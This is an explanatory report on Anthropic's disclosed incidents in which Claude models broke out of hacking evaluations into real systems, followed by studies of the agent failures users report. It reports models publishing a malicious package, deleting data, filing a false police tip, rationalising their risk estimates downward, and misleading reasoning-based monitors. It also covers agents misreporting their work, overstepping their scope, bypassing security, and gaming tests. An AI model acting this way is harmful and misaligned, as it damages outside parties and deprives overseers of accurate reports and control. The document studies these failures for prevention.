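Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model attacks a fictional company's machines to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the exercises that went wrong. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

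OpenAI had reported a related and larger incident on 21 July, in which its models broke out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents involving six runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The company could reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

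In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, found among records that the first search had missed. It had since scanned about 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The scan found no other incidents as severe.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | Whether it stopped |
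|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside system and read one person's details | Part of the exercise | Tried to quit before the break-in but could not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied a company's user data and deleted records | A real company, included in the exercise | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database | Simulated | No, the session ran out of time |
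| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | Simulated, and later real | Yes, after recognising that the target was real |

The Mythos 5 incident worried Anthropic most. The model planned to put the package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the fictional company to download it. It spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies examining new software, but one leaked credentials, which the model then used.

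### Ordinary tasks and the Philadelphia tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases reported on 9 October, which did not come from hacking exercises, into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

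On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the site's form, indicating it might have information about one of the cases.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than two months later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. They said in a statement that these cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

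Fortune quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the October cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The tip does not obviously fit that description, since nothing in the published account suggests that a restriction was in the way. Sending a tip is the natural example task for a page that collects them, and any tip Claude made up would be false. A more careful model would have recognised that this form should not be used for practice, but whoever designed the task had also let Claude submit made-up information to live websites.

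### Whether the models thought it was a simulation

In July Anthropic attributed the break-ins largely to the open connection and to the models' belief that everything they reached was simulated. Its evidence was the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out between actions. The models would have had some reason to believe this, because test designers include realistic details on purpose and Anthropic had told the models they were offline.

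By September Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation and said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. Its researchers had shown the results that Mythos 5 received during the attack, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Early on, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

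The researchers also reran the attack with altered evidence, starting from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. When there were signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, whatever the evidence. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack rarer. The model dropped its plan to publish the package only when a line in the results stated outright that the machine was on the public internet.

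These reruns began partway through a record that already pointed towards an attack, and another model supplied the later results, so the percentages may differ from those in a fresh test. The reruns still make the July explanation hard to defend for Mythos 5. Anthropic calls the fault biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic found no sign that the model was knowingly dishonest, although it admitted possible harm about twice as often when told that its answer was private (27% against 13%).

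Even an honest belief that the target was probably simulated would not have justified the attack. Asked partway through for the chance that its target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5%. Suppose that publishing the package gains 1 if the registry is simulated and loses 100 if it is real. By the reasoning behind LookOut's threshold, the average result is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05

With those values, the model should go ahead only if the chance that the target is real is below about 1%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding despite its 5% estimate, the model lowered the estimate to "1 to 2% or less" instead of stopping. It similarly lowered its estimate in 56% of such exchanges, and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

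Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The early Opus 4.6 seems to have made the same assumption. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, 87% of its reasoning treated the systems as part of the exercise, and only 1% considered that they might belong to someone else. For these two models, a clear list of permitted targets would probably have helped more than better evidence that the internet was real.

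### Carrying on when blocked

In three of the four incidents, the model began looking elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its intended target. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets before it broke into one. It stopped after identifying the target as real, but it continued in most reruns from nearby points, so it may have stopped only by chance.

Anthropic tested how readily Mythos 5 would abandon a course of action by inserting a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. When the reminder was the last thing in the record, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. This fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own work followed the reminder, and to 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The reminder lost much of its effect while still in the context window, whereas Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was probably lost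 in compaction. A rule stated at the start of a long task may therefore need to be repeated just before the actions it governs or, better, backed by an enforced limit.

A model may also carry on because it has no way to stop. SecurityWeek reports that the early Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented this. It then found the open connection and kept working until its computing budget ran out. An agent needs a way to report that a task can't be done, and the harness has to end the run when it receives that report.

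Training may explain why models keep going when they could stop. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Some tasks have faults that let it earn the reward by cheating, and others can be solved only by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of them for problems including cheating and broken tasks.

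To find out how such faulty tasks can affect a model, researchers trained one on 80 of them. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. The experiment shows that rewarding completion by any means can produce this kind of behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the actual break-ins, because the models involved had not trained on such a high concentration of faulty tasks.

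A separate inquiry into the biased reasoning found no single root cause. The researchers found examples in training records, but these did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks did not directly reward it. More training aimed at good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning. The inquiry leaves the origin of the persistence less settled, since a model can reason fairly about its situation and still refuse to give up.

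### Errors in setting up and watching the tests

The evidence for human error is the most direct, because Anthropic traced the open connection and has acknowledged it. Checking every route to the internet before the tests, or watching the runs as they happened, could have exposed the misunderstanding. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so there was time to watch. The company generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the records. It believes none of the break-ins would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

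The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as one problem in how companies obtain and control their tests, "rather than four independent model failures". This view is useful for preventing a repeat, since all four tests came from the same supplier and had the same fault, but it does not explain why one model stopped when it recognised a real target while another carried on.

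Another case also suggests that connections left open by mistake don't fully explain these actions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs. Giving live access to a model without its usual safeguards was risky, and the institute no longer does so as standard.

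### New controls and their gaps

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added software that detects and blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, make sure that each exercise can be solved, and monitor the runs continuously. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic cut internet access for all evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents.

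Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim that there is no access is false and may lead the model to conclude that whatever it reaches is simulated. The same problem arises when someone tells an agent that it is working on a copy of a database but means that it must not change the original.

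A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The new software that blocks actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably in tests. The automatic checks in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic examined closely.

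Newer models do better but still need such controls. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They may therefore take such actions less often on the real internet, but a model that mistook it for a simulation could behave the same way there.

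Cutting off the internet prevents further harm from evaluations, but it makes it harder to learn how agents behave on live websites, where Anthropic's customers use them. The restriction is sensible while monitoring is poor, and copies of real websites could replace some of the lost tests. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic has admitted its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer. The company is changing that training too.

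### How far this bears on ordinary use

The break-ins are a poor guide to how often an ordinary assistant would attack anyone, because Anthropic had instructed the models to attack something and had removed the safeguards it normally ships. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the rate for models with an open connection, because the review covered every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The UK institute's figure of nine in 43, about one in five, is closer to such a rate, but it comes from a single exercise.

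The October cases are more relevant to someone who asks an agent to find a document or fill in a form. They suggest that the habit of working around obstacles also appears, in a milder form, in everyday tasks. Anthropic says that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the break-ins, which it calls serious. That seems fair for the damage it knows about. But the Philadelphia tip did little harm partly because it was marked as spam in the site's records, and a more convincing one might have taken up detectives' time.

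Critics object to the delays as much as to the damage. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress called it troubling that the earliest incident then known, from April, went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review only after another company disclosed a similar failure. They also said Anthropic had refused to give them information they requested and was not taking the incidents seriously enough. Anthropic has since published much more and given METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

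The complaint about delay also applies to smaller users of agents. When an agent deletes its user's files, the user will usually notice, but a police department has no reason to suspect that software sent one of its tips. Whoever runs an agent on live websites should therefore keep a record of everything it submits to outsiders and check that record soon afterwards, while they can still withdraw a false form or warn its recipient.

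## What users report going wrong: a study of 163,487 posts

Most people who use agents have more ordinary complaints than the deleted databases and false police tips that make the news. Mittal and colleagues sorted failures described on Reddit into 23 kinds, surveyed 73 experienced users about them, and reviewed how much research exists on each.

### Twenty-three failures in seven groups

The posts came from 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers first read posts until they had 120 that described failures, 15 from each community, and drew up a list of failure categories from them. A language model then searched larger samples for failures that did not fit the list, and a researcher checked its suggestions. This added six categories, and the search ended when a new sample produced no more.

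The researchers counted only complaints about how an agent had carried out a task, such as a false claim to have finished. They left out service outages, general dissatisfaction, and problems that were too hard for the agent. A language model then applied these rules to all 163,487 posts and found failures in 4,367 of them. Some posts described more than one failure, for a total of 6,623.

| Group and share of instances | Failures in the group | Example |
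|---|---|---|
| Time and resources (29.0%) | Running without progress (15.4%), using far more than the task needs (9.1%), stopping too early (4.5%) | An agent stuck in a loop tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Adherence (26.8%) | Breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the plan (11.5%), making an unsuitable plan (1.8%), keeping to a plan after circumstances change (0.5%) | An agent planned a new email service for a program that already had one |
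| Misrepresentation (17.3%) | Misreporting what it did (10.3%), misdescribing files or systems (3.2%), its own tools (3.1%) or its sources (0.8%) | An agent with access to Gmail said it could not send email |
| Limits of authority (15.7%) | Scope expansion (7.5%), acting without asking (4.2%), bypassing security (1.3%), asking too often (1.2%), leaving its assigned role (0.8%), handing too much to other agents (0.6%) | An agent that was supposed to advise began rewriting the text |
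| Social norms (6.8%) | Overconfidence (3.6%), giving in to the user against the evidence (1.4%), excessive flattery or apology (1.3%), overrating its own work (0.5%) | An agent agreed with every piece of feedback |
| Exposure of information (2.5%) | The same | An agent revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Deceptive optimisation (1.9%) | Passing a check without doing the job | An agent told to make failing tests pass marked them to be skipped |

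Four failures account for half of all instances: running without progress, breaking an instruction, departing from the plan and misreporting what was done.

Asking too often counts as a failure too. In a scenario that the researchers based on users' reports, someone told an agent to split up a large file and allowed it to make edits, but the agent kept presenting its plan for approval. Users reported the opposite problem, an agent acting without asking, more than three times as often. That doesn't show that agents should ask more, because users are probably less likely to post about ten minutes of needless questions than about an agent that published unfinished code.

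### Running without progress

The most common complaint was that agents kept working but achieved nothing. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to add four languages to an app and went for coffee. After twenty minutes the agent had not changed any files, and after half an hour it had used up the day's allowance. Of the 17 survey participants who considered this failure, 11 had experienced it.

A harness can't easily detect that an agent is stuck, because an agent studying a large program may also go 20 minutes without editing anything. One participant now limits time and repeated attempts. A limit enforced by the harness caps what a stuck agent can waste, but it will also stop some tasks that were nearly finished. The harness could instead watch for a changed file or a new test result and, if neither appears for a set time, ask the user whether to continue.

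Researchers have paid little attention to agents that run without making progress. For each of the 23 kinds of failure, Mittal and colleagues looked for seven signs of an established field, such as a heavily cited paper, a shared benchmark or a workshop. For running without progress, they found only three papers on remedies, none of which studied agents working for a user. Researchers have not settled on a name for the problem, which has been called both an "infinite agentic loop" and "semantic livelock". Exposure of information is one of the three kinds with an established field, although only one of 14 participants had experienced it.

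Across all 23 kinds of failure, those that more people had experienced tended to have less developed research. The rank correlation was −0.46, on a scale from 1 if the two orderings are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. This mismatch may be justified, since a leak of private data can do far more harm than a wasted half hour. But only 20 of the 214 papers, benchmarks and events that the review found concerned agents acting for a user. AI agents did the searching, and they probably missed some items.

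### Agents' reports on their own work

One user's agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later discovered that it had left one of them unfinished. Such misreporting made up 10.3% of the instances on Reddit. The share was higher in records of actual work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 recorded sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early.

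A report can also mislead by leaving things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with the logs of 5,851 sessions, many of which Tang and colleagues had also used. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of these omissions are probably harmless, because few people want to hear about every file an agent opened. But the messages left out just as much in sessions that later needed correction, so a user can't take missing detail as a sign that something went wrong.

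The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work it had done. A user who checks the report against the plan they approved may therefore be wrongly reassured.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the agents' claims were false by having a language model judge them. The model accepted 37 of 63 claims that a human checker had rejected, so they drew no conclusion from its verdicts. Anyone who plans to have one model check another's report should likewise test the checker against human judgments.

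### Whether agents have become more obedient

Over the 18 months the posts cover, the share of adherence failures, in which agents ignored instructions or plans, fell from 31% to 21%. The share of failures involving time and resources rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, and that users have responded by delegating longer tasks, which give an agent more opportunity to waste time and money.

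Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because the shares add up to 100%. Suppose 31 of 100 reports concern adherence and 25 concern time and resources. If adherence reports fall to 18 and nothing else changes, 87 reports remain, and the same 25 now make up 29% of them, a rise of four points. The actual rise was about ten points, at 0.6 points a month, so this effect would explain less than half of it.

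In recorded sessions, Tang and colleagues found that episodes of all kinds became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, which fits the idea that agents improved. But broken rules, already the largest category at 38%, made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. This was true both in code editors and at the command line, so the growing use of command-line agents does not explain it.

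Both studies may be accurate for the data they used. A developer whose agent ignores an instruction will usually correct it immediately, which the record will show, but may no longer think the problem is worth a post. The fall in such posts on Reddit is therefore weak evidence that agents follow instructions better than they did. The drop in the overall rate of episodes is somewhat stronger evidence.

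### Why the posts do not give a failure rate

The 4,367 posts are 2.7% of the collection, but this is not a failure rate for agents, because many posts don't describe a task at all and people are less likely to post about successes. The communities also deal mainly with coding or with running language models, so failures in office work or travel booking may be quite different.

The classifier also missed some failures. In a check of 95 posts, 95% of its labels were correct, but it found only 66% of the failures that human readers identified. It had already flagged 70 of those posts, so it may miss more than a third of the failures in the full collection.

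The survey showed that people's memories are no better a guide. Before seeing any examples, participants described something that had gone wrong with an agent. Only about half described a specific delegation failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. When they later read a short story about a particular failure, many recognised it. For example, 13 of 16 people had experienced excessive flattery or apology, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

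The number of people who had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often people recalled it (a rank correlation of −0.06) or how often it appeared on Reddit (0.03). A company that asks its staff what goes wrong with their agents will therefore get an incomplete list. It would learn more by describing each kind of failure and asking who has seen it.

### The failures that are hard to notice

Each participant considered five kinds of failure and rated, from 1 to 5, how serious each was and how easy it was to notice. Participants tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61 across the 23 kinds). They rated bypassing security as the most serious, at 4.24 on average, followed by exposing information, at 4.14. They also rated acting without asking and misreporting completed work as both serious and hard to notice. They rated an agent misdescribing its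 tools (1.83) or asking too often (1.93) as the least serious.

This result has a wide margin of error. Only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, and with only 23 kinds of failure to compare, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.8.

In 178 of the 365 cases, participants also rated a failure they had never experienced and had to imagine. They rated failures 0.6 to 0.8 points more serious and 0.3 to 0.5 points harder to notice than people who had experienced them. The rarest failures would therefore tend to look more serious and harder to notice even if they were neither. This probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since average severity differed by 2.4 points between the mildest and most serious failures. Some participants may also have experienced a failure without noticing it, and so reported that they hadn't experienced it.

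In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what people notice by giving 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The researchers included Pattie Maes, who built the MIT assistants. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

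Participants found and fixed the error in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 they got wrong, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with agents made no difference, but advanced programmers caught 57% of the errors while beginners caught 17%, although the groups were small.

An obvious failure made people more careful, but one correct result afterward may be enough to put them off guard again. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the task right after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

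In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes in Tang and colleagues' sessions, the developer lost only effort or trust, and just 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. These figures include only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned, so they would leave out the hidden errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most of which nobody noticed.

### Regretting a task done well

Users can object to what an agent did even when the result is good. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this "delegation regret". They had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's email. In one task, OpenClaw drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student. Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the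 task.

| Task | Trust (1 to 5) | Wish for the agent to ask first (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The assignment check had the highest stakes, but students were as relaxed about it as they were about planning a schedule. The agent only told them which file to submit, and they could check the file first. The email, by contrast, reached another person and could not be recalled. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people want to be asked about actions that are both irreversible and visible to others, even when the stakes are moderate.

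Students gave the email task the lowest score for success, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so the quality of the email may partly explain their lower trust. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, which may have affected the results. The much larger gap in how much students wanted confirmation is harder to explain by quality alone.

Sending the email was part of the assigned task, so the agent had not exceeded its instructions. One student acknowledged telling it to send the email but still expected a chance to review it first. Giving an agent permission to send an email before it is written is different from approving what the email says.

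A preview before sending would deal with this, and 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews. Pochampally and colleagues also propose separate settings for each kind of action, similar to Claude Code's permission rules, so that the agent could ask before every email but not before a file search. For minor side effects, they suggest that the agent record them in a visible log instead of asking first. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file, which such a log would have shown.

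### Before, during and after a task

Mittal and colleagues propose interface changes for three stages of a task. Before starting, the agent would preview the whole job so that the user could correct misunderstandings. During the task, the display would group actions by the goal they serve instead of listing them in order. Afterwards, the system would provide evidence that does not depend on the agent's report, such as screenshots or a short replay. They did not build or test any of these changes.

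A preview helps most when the agent has misread the request. It helps less with the 11.5% of instances in which the agent departed from the plan, many of them after the user had approved it. For those, software has to compare the agent's work with the plan while the agent is working. Mittal and colleagues point out that researchers who study business processes already do this and call it "conformance checking".

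*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display similar to the second proposal. Twelve people judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. They saw only the usual list of steps for half the questions, and for the other half they also saw the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant text or screenshot.

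With the new display, people who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds to do so, down from 271. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, up from 35. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from no longer rejecting correct answers. When they missed an error, their confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the old display.

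The new display took its information from the agent's own reasoning, so it put a green tick beside any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. This supports the third proposal, because tidying the agent's account may only make its mistakes more convincing. To check whether a ticket is for the right day, the user needs to see the booking page itself.

An earlier test by the same group compared three kinds of summary. People caught 65% of wrong answers with a list of requirements and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps, though the tasks were not evenly matched. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. These results give some support to organising a display by what the user asked for.

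Long tasks produce more evidence than anyone will read, so another approach is to have a second model choose what the user should check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts code or logged actions into groups by fixed rules and links each group to its source. A monitoring model then looks for decisions that deserve the user's attention, such as leaving incomplete records out of an analysis.

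Their method improved most results across eight models. When the researchers had secretly changed what a program did, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the evidence rose from 0.46 to 0.67. On records of real sessions, its score for identifying the decision to check rose only from 0.48 to 0.49. Sun and colleagues also tried the method on five research tasks but did not test whether it helps people catch more errors.

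### What users do instead

Mittal and colleagues asked participants how they would change the way they worked after a failure. The most common answer was to rewrite the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the measures they described. Participants said they would adjust permissions mainly when an agent had overstepped its authority, and check the work themselves mainly when it had misreported something or gamed a test.

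Better instructions make sense when the request was vague. Tang and colleagues traced 44% of misread requests to gaps in what the developer had asked for. Better instructions help less when the agent ignores them. In 74% of the episodes with broken rules, the agent seemed to have received the rule clearly and failed to follow it. A language model assigned these causes, and its labels matched those of human experts only 72% of the time, but the difference between the two kinds of failure is large.

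People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions than people who had experienced it. Mittal and colleagues regard the experienced users as more pragmatic. The kinds of failure may explain some of the difference, because the most common in the survey included flattery and overconfidence, which permission settings can't prevent.

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The first two take place before the agent has done anything wrong.

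One of Mittal and colleagues' participants combined several of these methods after an agent made changes nobody had asked for. The participant discarded all of the agent's work and redid the intended fix by hand, but rated the failure as only slightly serious and was willing to delegate again. Since then, the participant has stated each task's limits explicitly and checked the changed lines before saving them instead of trusting the agent's summary.
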